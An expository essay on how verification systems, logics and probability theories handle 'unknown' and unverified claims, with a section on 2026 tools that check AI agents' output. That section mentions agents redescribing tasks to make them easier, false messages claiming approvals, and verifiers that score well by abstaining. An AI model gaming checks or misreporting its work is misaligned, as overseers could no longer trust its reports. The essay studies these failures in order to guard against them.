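Other recent designs explicitly guard against this mistake. *MECA* (2026), a system that constructs mathematical conjectures, requires a refutation to meet the same standard as a proof, labels everything else "unresolved", and records engineering failures separately. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) checks whether an AI agent met each criterion of a task, and requires at least one piece of verified evidence for a verdict of either "met" or "unmet".

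### Why "unknown" can't be eliminated

More computing time eventually settled the case of 42, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no amount of time and ingenuity can settle every question about computer programs.

His example, now called the halting problem, is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Running the program can verify that it stops, because an observer may see it stop. But if it is still going after an hour or a century, it may stop in the next minute or never, so running it can never refute the claim that it stops. Refuting the claim takes a proof, such as one showing that the program returns to exactly the same state it was in before and must therefore repeat itself forever. Such proofs exist for many programs, but no method can find one for every program that runs forever.

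Turing's argument also shows where "unknown" has to appear. Suppose a procedure H takes any program and always finishes with "stops", "runs forever" or "unknown", and suppose its definite verdicts are never wrong. A programmer can then write a program D that applies H to D itself and does the following:

- if H returns "stops", D runs forever;
- if H returns anything else, D stops.

H can't return "stops", because D would then run forever and H would be wrong. It can't return "runs forever" either, because D would then stop. So H must return "unknown", and D stops.

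Anyone who runs D will see it stop, so a procedure with a larger budget can verify the claim that H could not. But the programmer can then write a new D that the larger procedure cannot verify, so each improvement settles more programs but never all of them.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could determine whether a program halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. A procedure with realistic limits on time and memory will often have to return "unknown", even though the question has an answer.

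Equations have the same problem. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a whole-number solution.

### Logic solvers

Many software verifiers pass their hardest questions to a logic solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy every constraint in a list. It returns "sat" (satisfiable) if it finds such values, "unsat" if it proves that none exist, and "unknown" if it does neither.

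To prove a claim about all inputs, an engineer asks the solver for an input that breaks it. For example, to prove that x² − x is never negative, the engineer asks for an x with x² − x < 0. For whole numbers, the solver answers "unsat", which verifies the claim. If fractions are allowed, it answers "sat" and gives an example such as x = 0.5, which refutes the claim. "Sat" therefore means the claim is false, which is easy to get backwards.

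A "sat" answer is easy to check by putting the values into the constraints. "Unsat" is harder to check because it means that no values work, and there may be infinitely many to rule out. SMT-COMP, an annual competition for solvers, has separate tracks in 2026 for validating the values behind "sat" and for "unsat cores", which are parts of the constraint list that are already contradictory. Under SMT-COMP's 2025 rules, a core earns no point if no solver can verify it. This check is weaker than checking a full proof, because several solvers could share a mistake.

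A claim can also stay unverified when the solver returns a definite result for every query. The shortlist for 1987 implies that exactly one of Berg and Lund won. The solver returns "sat" if we add "Berg won" to these constraints, and also if we add "Berg did not win" instead. The records are compatible with both, so they don't settle the claim. More computing time might have been enough if the solver had returned "unknown", but here only new evidence would help.

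In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models*, Arora and Rao (2017) use a similar pair of questions for software with an unfinished or untested part. They first assume the worst about every unknown fact. If the system still meets its requirement, the requirement is verified. Otherwise they assume the best, and if the system still fails, the requirement is refuted. If neither happens, the result is "?".

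Suppose at least 90% of messages have to arrive. If 92% arrive by routes that certainly work, the untested part can't matter. If 12% certainly get lost, it can't matter either. But if 85% certainly arrive, 5% certainly get lost and 10% go through the untested part, the result depends on that part. (The rules for combining such unknown facts have truth tables of their own.)

### Watching a system while it runs

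A runtime monitor checks events against a rule as they happen. It has only a finite record, but the rule may cover the whole future. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart developed a three-valued scheme for this in the 2000s. The monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation of the record satisfies the rule, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rule that a reactor must cool down at some point. Once the reactor has cooled down, the rule is verified for good. Until then, the monitor can't refute the rule, because the reactor may still cool down. If a rule says that something must *always* hold, one violation refutes it, but no finite record can verify it.

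"Every request is eventually answered" combines the two, and no finite record can prove or refute it. An open request may still be answered later, and a system that has answered every request so far may never answer the next one.

| Rule for a system that never shuts down | Can a finite record verify it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor cools down at some point | Yes | No |
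| The server never sends a password unencrypted | No | Yes, by one such message |
| Every request is eventually answered | No | No |
| Every request is answered within five seconds | No | Yes, by one late answer |

A monitor for the third rule would return "inconclusive" for as long as it ran. Bauer and his colleagues later split "inconclusive" into "presumably true", for a record with no open requests, and "presumably false", for a record with an open request. The new labels are useful to an operator, but they describe only the record so far and don't guarantee what will happen later.

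Engineers often replace the third rule with the fourth, which a monitor can at least refute. But the two rules differ, since a server that answers after six seconds breaks the fourth and may still satisfy the third. If the server shuts down for good and its log is complete, the problem disappears, because the record has no further continuations.

### What to do after "unknown"

An "unknown" can show where to look next. Interval arithmetic, which computes limits for a program's output, provides an example. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1, and that x² − x + 0.5 must never be negative. Over this range, x² lies between 0 and 1 and −x lies between −1 and 0, so the method gives limits of −0.5 and 1.5. This result is inconclusive because the method treats the two occurrences of x as if they could have different values, which makes the limits too wide.

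The program can then split the range and try again.

| Range of x | Limits of the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Unknown, so split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.75 | Verified |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.25 to 1 | Unknown, so split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5625 | Verified |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.0625 to 0.75 | Verified |

The verified pieces cover the whole range, so the claim is verified. After the first split, only the upper half was still unknown, so the program did no further work on the lower half.

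Large systems need the same kind of refinement. A verifier may save time by merging many program states into one, but lose information it needs. Arora and Rao note that "unknown" then means the model should be less abstract. A simplified model may also contain a counterexample that the real program can't produce. Many verifiers test each counterexample on the real program and, if it can't occur there, add the missing detail to the model and repeat the search.

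If the model is already exact, the only option left may be to search longer. Bounded model checking examines all runs of a program up to a fixed number of steps. If it finds no violation within 20 steps, it can search up to 40. This can go on indefinitely, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

*MECA* records why each case stayed unresolved, because the reason determines the next step. A hard proof calls for more effort, but if the statement is ambiguous or missing an assumption, somebody has to rewrite it before more searching makes sense.

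### How SV-COMP scores wrong verdicts

The annual Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, gives programs and specifications to automatic verifiers. A verifier returns "true" if it concludes that the program meets the specification, "false" if it finds a violation, or "unknown". It must support a "true" or "false" verdict with a witness, which separate programs called validators check. In SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, "unknown" also covers crashes and running out of time or memory.

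Beyer's *Software Verification and Witness Validation* defines the scoring for SV-COMP 2024, and the 2026 results still refer to that definition.

| Verdict | Points if correct and confirmed | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "True" (the program meets the specification) | +2 | −32 |
| "False" (the program violates it) | +1 | −16 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

One wrong verdict cancels sixteen correct verdicts of the same kind. A wrong "true" carries the largest penalty and is also more dangerous, because it leaves an error in a program that people now trust, whereas a false alarm mostly wastes time.

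Suppose a verifier proves 60 of 100 programs correct and can't decide the other 40, of which 36 are correct and 4 contain errors. If it returns "unknown" for all 40, it scores 120 points, two for each proof. If it returns "true" for all 40, it is right about 36 of them but loses 32 points for each of the four wrong answers, or 128 in total. A correct verdict earns points only if a validator confirms the witness, so the verifier ends on −8 if none of the 36 are confirmed. Even if all 36 were confirmed, it would score only 64.

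The 2026 results also suggest that finding proofs and finding counterexamples are different skills. For C programs, the top three tools for "true" verdicts were UAutomizer, Goblint and Mopsa. Of these, only UAutomizer was also in the top three for "false" verdicts, where Symbiotic came first. UAutomizer won the overall ranking for C.

### Three designs for checking AI output

In 2026 several research groups applied these ideas to the output of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. The groups mean different things by a negative verdict.

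Eureka organises agents for long research problems such as open conjectures. It follows the basic design closely. One verifier checks certificates that a result is correct, another checks certificates that it is wrong, and Eureka returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive".

Some requirements can't be proved exactly, such as a method succeeding at least 90% of the time. Wong and colleagues check these with a confidence interval. The result is "pass" if the interval runs from 92% to 97%, "fail" if it runs from 80% to 88%, and "inconclusive" if it runs from 85% to 95%. Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if somebody keeps looking at the data and stops when the result looks good, so Eureka uses a kind that stays valid whenever the test stops. The chance of a wrong "pass" or "fail" is at most the chosen error rate, for example 5%.

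In tests on 170 long tasks, Eureka issued 3,948 acceptance certificates, and Wong and colleagues observed no acceptance without one. This is evidence that the system follows its rule, but concluding that a certificate is correct still requires assuming that the verifiers are sound.

PCM is a protocol for messages between agents. One agent might ask another to refund $120 and claim that a person called Alice approved it. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, has the sender attach records from a log that it can't write to itself, and the receiver gives each claim one of three results:

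- "Proven" means that a record written by somebody other than the agent shows what the claim states.
- "Unproven" means that there is no evidence, that the agent's own report is the only evidence, or that the receiver can't tell whether a record matches.
- "Failed" means that the claim is malformed, that its evidence doesn't pass the checks, or that the attached records contradict the claim or don't show it.

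"Failed" is therefore much broader than "refuted". An agent that attaches an irrelevant record to a true claim can get "failed", while the same claim with no evidence would get "unproven". Ghosh's reason, for approvals, is that the sender chooses its evidence and can always include the right records. This is again Walton's middle premise, that the sender would have shown the approval if it were real. The premise is reasonable for a competent sender but can fail for a clumsy one. Strictness seems right for a refund, since an honest agent can send the message again.

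PCM also can't prove that something did *not* happen, such as that an agent never contacted a website, because the sender controls the evidence and could leave out a record of the contact.

Agent-as-a-Verifier checks finished computer tasks. One part of the system works out the task's requirements without seeing the agent's account of its work, so that the agent can't make the task easier by redescribing it. Other parts run a check for each requirement. The finished work gets one of five verdicts:

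- "verified": every check succeeded, with conclusive evidence;
- "supported": every check succeeded, but some of the evidence was limited;
- "partial": every check that could run succeeded, but some could not run;
- "unverified": for example, a check crashed, or all the evidence came from the agent's own record;
- "refuted": conclusive evidence showed that the work breaks a mandatory requirement.

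The steps in the agent's reasoning also get verdicts. Each claim takes the weakest status among its own checks and the claims it relies on, so a claim that passes its own checks but relies on an unverified claim counts as unverified. This stops an agent from building a confident argument on a guess.

When a supporting claim is refuted, the rule also counts every claim that relies on it as refuted, which goes too far. Suppose a researcher concludes from a photograph that Berg won, because it seems to show her with the trophy, but the woman in it turns out to be Lund's sister. The photograph is no longer evidence that Berg won, but she may still have won, so the claim should go back to "unverified". Sun and colleagues avoid this problem where it matters most by exempting the final result from the rule. They judge it only against the task's requirements, since a bad argument can lead to a correct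 result.

An agent that could use the verifier while it worked solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without it. On 50 computer-security tasks, it solved 45 with the verifier and 37 without it. If the agent tried to finish a Terminal-Bench task without a certificate, the system sent it back to work up to three times. Runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, so some of the improvement may come from the extra work rather than the verdicts.

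### Where these procedures still go wrong

A sound procedure can verify the wrong claim. When Ghosh tested PCM on 712 false messages, it rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. All ten cited something that had happened but was later undone. In five of them, the software had passed its tests, but the tests failed after somebody changed the code. PCM checks whether the tests passed at some point, while the receiver presumably wants to know whether they pass now.

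An overly literal specification causes the opposite error. One Terminal-Bench task named three software libraries that a program could use. Sun and colleagues' verifier refuted a program that also imported "sys", a standard Python module, although the program had passed the benchmark. The verifier made the same mistake with a stronger language model, which suggests that the problem was in how the system turned the instructions into requirements.

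Faulty checkers are the other main cause, especially when the checker is a language model. In one task, the agent had to use a particular version of a program, but the record that would have shown the version number was corrupted. The weaker of the two models that Sun and colleagues tried as checkers found no version number and returned "refuted", treating missing evidence as a counterexample. The stronger model did not count the missing line as evidence either way, found other evidence of the version and verified the work. In another attempt at the same task, the weaker model verified a wrong answer because it had checked the answer against the agent's own calculation.

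A procedure can also be sound simply because it never gives a definite answer. Ghosh proves that the most basic PCM receiver, which doesn't check evidence, never marks any claim as proven. In SV-COMP, a verifier that always returned "unknown" would score 0 and so finish above any competitor with a negative total.

Some tests can reward this behaviour. Sun and colleagues had their verifier choose the best of five attempts at each task. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed, the verifier succeeded on 30, while a method that used the same language model to give each attempt a numerical score succeeded on 24. But a task counted as a success if *any* of the top-ranked attempts had passed, and attempts with equal certificates stayed tied. A verifier that gave all five attempts identical certificates would therefore have succeeded on all 36 tasks. The comparison is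 hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 30 successes involved a tie for the top rank.

A fair test has to include true claims and count how many the procedure verifies. PCM proved 76 of 78 honest claims that had independent evidence. The other two concerned requests for web pages that did not exist.

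## What an unverified result says that a probability does not

Software that checks a claim with several parts has to combine the results for the parts. One common method treats "unknown" as a third truth value and combines the results with a truth table. Another assigns every unverified claim a probability of 0.5. Both methods give wrong results in cases simple enough to work out by hand.

### Kleene's truth tables

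The American logician Stephen Kleene devised the usual tables in the 1930s for computations that may never finish. "Not" turns true into false and false into true, and leaves unknown unchanged. The other two tables are below. The order of A and B makes no difference.

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| True | False | False | True |
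| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | False | False | Unknown |
| False | False | False | False |

An "and" is false if either part is false, so the table gives "false" even when the other part is unknown. Console, Guagliardo and Libkin (2016), in *Approximations and Refinements of Certain Answers via Many-Valued Logics*, point out that learning more about the parts never reduces what is known about the whole. New information can therefore turn an "unknown" into "true" or "false", but it never overturns a definite result.

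Kleene's truth tables are not complete. If nobody knows whether Berg won, "Berg won" and "Berg did not win" are both unknown. The table then gives "unknown" for "Berg won or Berg did not win", although that sentence is certainly true. *A Three-Valued Logic for Software Specification and Validation* (Konikowska, Tarlecki and Blikle, 1991) distinguishes formulas that are always true from formulas that are never false, which are the same formulas when there are only two truth values. In Kleene's logic, "p or not p" is never false, but it isn't always true.

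No truth table can give the right result for every "or" sentence. The shortlist shows that either Berg or Lund won, so "Berg won or Lund won" is verified. If the archive has no record of the weather at the ceremony, "Berg won or it rained" is unverified. The parts of both sentences are all unverified, but a table has only one entry for "unknown or unknown", so it must be wrong about one of the two sentences. Kleene's table cautiously gives "unknown", so it fails to verify the first sentence but doesn't wrongly verify the second.

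The main reason not to treat "unverified" as a truth value is that the truth of "A or B" depends only on whether A is true and whether B is true, but whether "A or B" is verified depends on the evidence, which can show that one of the two claims is true without showing which.

### The customer with no age

Many business databases use SQL, a query language that follows Kleene's tables. In SQL, a missing value is a "null", and any comparison with a null is unknown. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, of whom 700 are recorded as 18 or over, 250 are recorded as under 18, and 50 have no age on file. A query for customers 18 or over returns the 700, and a query for customers under 18 returns the 250. The other 50 appear in neither list because SQL returns only the rows for which the condition is true.

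That is reasonable for each query alone. But a query for everyone who is "18 or over, or under 18" also returns only 950 people, although every customer fits that description. Libkin (2015) gives an example of the same form in *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers*.

He also describes a more dangerous case. Suppose an accountant asks for every invoice whose number does not appear in the table of payments. If even one payment has no invoice number, it might belong to any invoice, so SQL cannot establish that any particular invoice is unpaid. It returns an empty list, which the accountant may well read as "everyone has paid".

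Database researchers have a better standard, called certain answers. A row is a certain answer if the query returns it no matter how the missing values in the database are filled in. A customer with no age on file is a certain answer to "18 or over, or under 18" because every age satisfies it, but she is not a certain answer to either condition alone.

SQL can miss answers that are certain, and it can also return answers that are not. Suppose one table lists the shortlisted poets, Berg and Lund, and another lists the winner, with the name left blank. A programmer first asks for the losers, the shortlisted poets who are not in the winner table. Comparing either name with the blank gives unknown, so SQL returns nobody. The programmer then asks for the shortlisted poets who are not among the losers. The list of losers is empty, so SQL returns both Berg and Lund as winners.

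Libkin traces this kind of error to the point where the first query passes its result to the second. The first query returns only the rows for which its condition is true, so its result does not distinguish rows where the condition was false from rows where it was unknown. The "not" then turns both into true. The database engine is applying the same rule as the archive, that "no record means false", but in a place where the programmer is unlikely to notice it.

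Libkin's repair separates rows at every step into those certainly in the answer, those certainly not in it, and the rest. Negating an unknown then leaves it unknown, and Libkin proves that any row the repaired procedure returns is a certain answer if it contains only ordinary values. The procedure would return neither poet as the winner. But it still uses Kleene's tables, so it would omit the customers with no age on file from the combined list.

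Finding every certain answer can take far too long. If each of the 50 missing ages could be any of 100 values, the database has 10^100 possible completions. Many queries, including the one about ages, have shortcuts, but Console and colleagues note that the general problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Console and colleagues also add a fourth value for a row that is in the answer under some ways of filling in the missing data but not under others. Plain "unknown" covers both this case and the case where a procedure could not work out the answer. A user who sees the fourth value knows that more computing won't help and that somebody has to find the missing data.

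### Ten unverified claims and ten coin tosses

Libkin writes false, unknown and true as 0, ½ and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. The ½ doesn't combine the way a probability does. If ten claims each have the value ½, their conjunction also has the value ½, so it is unknown. If ten independent claims each have a probability of ½, the probability that all ten are true is (½)^10, or 1/1024.

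The probability that ten tosses of a fair coin all land heads is 1/1024. For ten rumours that nobody has checked, the only justified result is that their conjunction is also unverified, or refuted if some of them contradict each other. That result is the same whether each rumour has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. If the rumours are independent, the probability of the conjunction is about 0.35 in the first case and one in ten billion in the second.

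A system that assigns 0.5 to every unverified claim will therefore draw strong conclusions from no information. It will assign a probability above 99.9% to at least one of the ten rumours being false, and the same probability to at least one being true.

Those conclusions also assume that the claims are independent, which nobody has checked. Suppose all ten rumours come from a diarist who either always told the truth or always lied, with equal probability. Each rumour still has a probability of 0.5, but the probability that all ten are true is now 0.5 as well. If nothing is known about how ten claims at 0.5 are related, the probability that all are true could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

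Replacing the numbers with a word such as "likely" causes a similar problem. Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, gives the example of a lottery that draws one of three numbers. The number is likely not 1, and it is likely not 2. But if both are true, the number is 3, which is unlikely.

### The weight of evidence

A probability of 0.5 can rest on a lot of evidence or on none. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the "weight" of an argument. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always increases the weight. Suppose a researcher gives Berg an even chance of having won, then finds a letter that suggests she won and a diary that suggests, equally strongly, that she lost. The probability is still 0.5, but its weight has increased.

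Keynes kept the distinction in his later work on economics. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) cites a footnote in his *General Theory* where he explains that by "very uncertain" he does not mean "very improbable".

Many people care about this difference when they bet. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences if a person simply wants the better chance of winning. The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, while the second requires the reverse, since yellow wins in both of its bets.

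This doesn't show that they are right to care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports another explanation, that people suspect a stranger who offers a bet knows something about the urn. If so, ordinary probabilities can account for their choices.

Choosing a probability can also be easy when there is little evidence. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) gives the example of the claim that the number of people born in 1984 was even. Hardly anyone has evidence about it, but 50% is clearly the right level of confidence. He contrasts this with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It isn't clear how probable anyone should think it is that the next object will be toothpaste.

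### Intervals for ignorance

Some theories use two numbers for cases like the bag. In the theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, a person divides one unit of belief into support for the claim, support for its negation, and a part that the evidence leaves uncommitted. The lower number is the support for the claim, and the upper number is that support plus the uncommitted part.

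| Situation | For | Against | Uncommitted | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, on a coin known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | [0.5, 0.5] |
| A claim about which one knows nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| A witness who is 80% likely to be reliable says "yes" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | [0.8, 1] |
| A claim proved beyond doubt | 1 | 0 | 0 | [1, 1] |

In the third row, the remaining 0.2 does not count against the claim, because an unreliable witness may still be right. Ordinary probability leaves nothing uncommitted, because any probability not assigned to a claim is assigned to its negation.

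Imprecise probability, a related approach, represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. For a coin known to be fair, every member gives heads a probability of 0.5. For a coin that could have any bias, the members' probabilities for heads may range from 0 to 1.

It is tempting to read the width of the interval as a measure of how little evidence there is. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes’s 'Weight of arguments'*, defends a measure of this kind, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg had suggested. But conflicting evidence causes trouble. Suppose two independent witnesses, each 80% likely to be reliable, contradict each other about Berg. Dempster's rule for combining evidence rules out the possibility that both are reliable and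 rescales what is left:

- only the first witness is reliable: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, or 0.44 after rescaling;
- only the second is reliable: also 0.44;
- neither is reliable: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 0.11 after rescaling.

The interval is about [0.44, 0.56], which is close to the interval for a fair coin. With a set of probability functions, the same dispute can produce a wide interval that looks like ignorance. So a reader can't tell from the width alone whether sources disagree.

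### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can agree that weight matters and still see no need for intervals. Besides a probability for heads, they can assign probabilities to the possible *chances* of heads, and the spread of those probabilities already records the weight.

The standard example uses Beta distributions. Beta(1,1) treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each head adds 1 to the first number and each tail adds 1 to the second, so Beta(500,500) represents the beliefs of someone who started from Beta(1,1) and saw 499 heads and 499 tails. The probability of heads on the next toss is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

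| | Beta(1,1) | Beta(500,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads on the next toss, after 8 heads in 10 tosses | 9/12 = 0.75 | 508/1010, about 0.503 |
| Ten heads in a row, before any new tosses | 1/11 | about 1/980 |

The two people agree about the next toss but would learn very different amounts from the same ten tosses. They also disagree from the start about how likely ten heads in a row is. With an unfamiliar coin, each head makes a bias towards heads more likely, so a long run is much less surprising. The same is true of ten claims from a single source of unknown reliability. If every level of reliability is equally likely, the probability that all ten are true is 1/11, compared with 1/1024 if each claim independently had a 1/2 chance of being true.

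Nobody can rerun the 1987 prize like a coin toss, but a Bayesian can still record how far new evidence would move the probability that Berg won. If nobody has read the local newspaper, a good search of it would move that probability a long way from 0.5, up or down, whereas no newspaper would much change the probability that a fair coin will land heads tomorrow.

This answers the charge that probability theory cannot represent weight, but it doesn't justify reporting a single number. The information about weight is in the whole distribution, and someone who receives only its average, 0.5, doesn't have it.

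Assigning a probability also raises the question of where the starting distribution comes from. If one expresses ignorance by treating every value as equally likely, the result depends on what one measures. Suppose an ice crystal takes between one and two hours to fall a kilometre. If every time in that range is equally likely, the probability that it takes less than 90 minutes is 1/2. If every speed between 0.5 and 1 kilometre per hour is equally likely, that probability is 2/3. Some Bayesians answer that the choice to measure time or speed reflects evidence about the subject. That may be true of a physicist who studies clouds, but it is less convincing for someone who knows nothing about them.

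### Does a decision need a single number?

People who act on a claim have to choose something, and the usual theory of choice multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Elga argues that perfectly rational people therefore need exact probabilities. He imagines someone who knows that she will get two offers, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't.
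- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is a mistake. If the probability of rain is p, Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and Bet B is worth 25p − 10. Anyone with an exact p will accept A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, and so will always accept at least one. For someone whose probability is the interval [0.1, 0.8], the average value of A is between −$5 and $12.50, and that of B is between −$7.50 and $10. If she may refuse any bet whose average value could be negative, she may refuse both.

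She could avoid this by always using the midpoint of her interval, 0.45. Elga replies that she would then assign a value of exactly $45 to a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, although she used an interval because her evidence did not support such an exact figure.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person must handle a sequence of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Elga has also accepted that at least one decision rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets. The person offered the bets seems to have a simple way out in this case. She knows about both offers in advance, so she can compare whole plans, and "take both" beats "refuse both" by $5 for every probability in her interval. Finding a rule that works well in every other sequence of choices is harder, and the rules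 philosophers have proposed give strange results in some of them.

Even if Elga is right about perfectly rational people, an archive doesn't have to supply an exact probability, because its readers have different evidence and different things at stake. An interval may also be enough. If a museum will put up a plaque for Berg only if the probability that she won is above 0.9, the interval [0.1, 0.8] rules it out. An exact number would be useful to a museum with a threshold of 0.5, and the archivist may be better able than the museum to estimate it.

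### Learning from a state of ignorance

New evidence can also change intervals in strange ways. Suppose a clerk who knows the 1987 result takes a fair coin and paints over both faces, so that nobody else can tell heads from tails. On the heads side he writes the true statement, either "Berg won" or "Berg lost", and on the tails side he writes the false one. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "Berg won" facing up.

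If Berg won, those words are on the heads side, so the coin landed heads. If she lost, it landed tails. The probability of heads now equals the probability that Berg won. Someone who gave heads exactly 0.5 before looking, and whose interval for Berg winning is [0, 1], must now use [0, 1] for heads as well. The same would have happened if "Berg lost" had landed face up. Philosophers call this widening "dilation".

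Roger White, who devised the puzzle in 2010, takes it as a sign that something is wrong with the theory. If a person knows that her probability will be the interval [0, 1] whatever she sees, it is odd for it to be exactly 0.5 now. The theory also implies that free information can make her less certain, whatever that information turns out to be.

Thinking of the committee makes the widening easier to accept. All its members give heads 0.5 before the toss. After the toss, "the coin landed heads" and "Berg won" are either both true or both false, so a member who is confident that Berg won is confident of heads, and a member who doubts it expects tails. Each has reasoned correctly, and it seems right that they now disagree about the coin, because they already disagreed about Berg. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of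 theories, so the puzzle is not specific to intervals.

In practice, a researcher who starts from [0, 1] can never learn anything from ordinary evidence. An empty search with a detection probability of 0.9 and very few false alarms cuts the odds on a claim to about a tenth. But [0, 1] covers all odds from zero upwards without limit, and dividing that whole range by ten leaves it unchanged, so the interval after the search is still [0, 1]. If the researcher starts from [0.1, 0.9], the same search narrows the interval to about [0.01, 0.48].

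Some defenders of imprecise probability conclude that [0, 1] is never a reasonable starting point, or that it describes a person's beliefs incompletely. Either way, software should not store [0, 1] for every unverified claim and then try to update it. An "unverified" status avoids this problem because a later check can replace it.

### Reporting a status and a probability

The label "unverified" alone doesn't let anyone rank claims or estimate how many are true. Suppose an editor is planning an anthology of prizewinners, and three poets' prizes are unverified. If the editor also knows that the prizes have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05 of being real, the editor can plan the book's length around an expected 1.45 winners and see that the third poet probably doesn't belong in it.

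A probability alone doesn't show whether anyone checked, or how. All these claims have a probability of about 0.5:

| Claim | What lies behind the number |
|---|---|
| Berg won; nobody has looked beyond the shortlist | Two candidates and no reason to prefer either |
| Berg won; a letter had raised the probability to 0.91 | A good newspaper search that found nothing |
| Berg won; two reliable witnesses disagree | Strong evidence on both sides |
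| A fair coin will land heads tomorrow | A thousand earlier tosses |

The best next step differs in each case. Someone should read the newspaper in the first, re-examine the letter in the second and question the witnesses in the third. In the fourth, nothing will help until tomorrow.

Calling every claim with a probability above 0.99 "verified" would hide whether anyone had checked it. Before anyone sees the result of a lottery with a million tickets and one prize, the claim that a particular ticket lost has a probability of 0.999999. Nobody has checked that claim, and the owner has good reason to keep the ticket. If the minutes name Berg as the winner of a prize and the secretary gets about one year's entry in a thousand wrong, the claim that she won might have a probability of about 0.999. That is lower than the probability for the ticket, but the archive can reasonably call her prize verified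 because it has compared the claim with a record of what happened.

The strongest objection to reporting both a probability and a verification status is that a probability requires a prior, and a system may have no good basis for one. The prior for Berg was easy to set because the shortlist had two names, but a rumour from an anonymous account usually comes with nothing comparable. A made-up prior gives a number that looks more exact than it is, and busy readers may ignore the status beside it.

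The archive could instead describe its search: "Unverified. The minutes for 1987 are missing. We searched the local newspaper with a method that finds about nine in ten known winners and found no mention of Berg." Each reader can then work out a new probability from her own prior, so the archive doesn't have to choose one for her.

If the system has a reasonable prior, it should give its own estimate too, because most readers will not do the calculation. Whether such estimates deserve trust depends on how well calibrated they are. Collecting ranges as well as exact figures may also help. Lyon (2017) combines precise and imprecise probabilities in one model and presents empirical results on how this can make a group's pooled estimates more accurate.

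### When the sources contradict each other

A status can also carry more information if "unverified" has more than one form. In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed that a computer with several sources give each claim one of four values, depending on whether its sources report the claim as true, false, both, or neither. If the newspaper names Berg and the printed programme names Lund, the value of "Berg won" is "both". If there is no newspaper and no programme, the value is "neither".

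Belnap ordered the values by truth and by knowledge. In the truth order, "told false" is lowest, "told true" is highest, and "neither" and "both" lie between them. In the knowledge order, "neither" is lowest and "both" is highest, because a computer with contradictory reports has received more information than one with no reports. For Berg, "neither" and "both" each mean that her claim is unverified.

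The fourth value in Belnap's logic also keeps a contradiction from affecting unrelated claims. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a database containing both "Berg won" and "Berg did not win" would imply that every poet in the region had won.

Belnap's values describe what the sources reported, and it is risky to treat them as the results of a check. In his system, "A and B" counts as told true if sources have reported that both parts are true, and as told false if a source has reported that either part is false. Suppose that the sources conflict about A and that there are no reports about B. "A and B" is then told false, because there is a report against A, and it isn't told true, because there is no report in favour of B. Software that displayed this combined value as "refuted" would be unsound, because the evidence about A was evenly balanced and there was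 none about B.

### Suspending judgement

A person who neither believes nor disbelieves a claim may have thought about it carefully or may never have heard of it. In *Suspended Judgment* (2013), the philosopher Jane Friedman argues that only someone who has thought about the claim can be suspending judgement. Someone who has never heard of Anna Berg has no belief about her prize, but isn't neutral about it either. Friedman adds that thinking about a question is not enough, since a person can do so for a minute, get distracted and forget it. She concludes that suspending judgement is an attitude in its own right, a kind of neutrality about a question.

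In *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief*, from the same year, she argues that this attitude does not correspond to any particular probability. For example, a careful person who has not seen how ten fair coins landed may suspend judgement about whether each coin landed heads, which has a probability of 1/2. It seems reasonable to suspend judgement about whether all ten did, too, although the probability of that is 1/1024. One can object that the person should believe that the coins did not all land heads. But anyone who accepts that should also believe, before a lottery draw, that a given ticket will lose, and many philosophers are unwilling to go that far.

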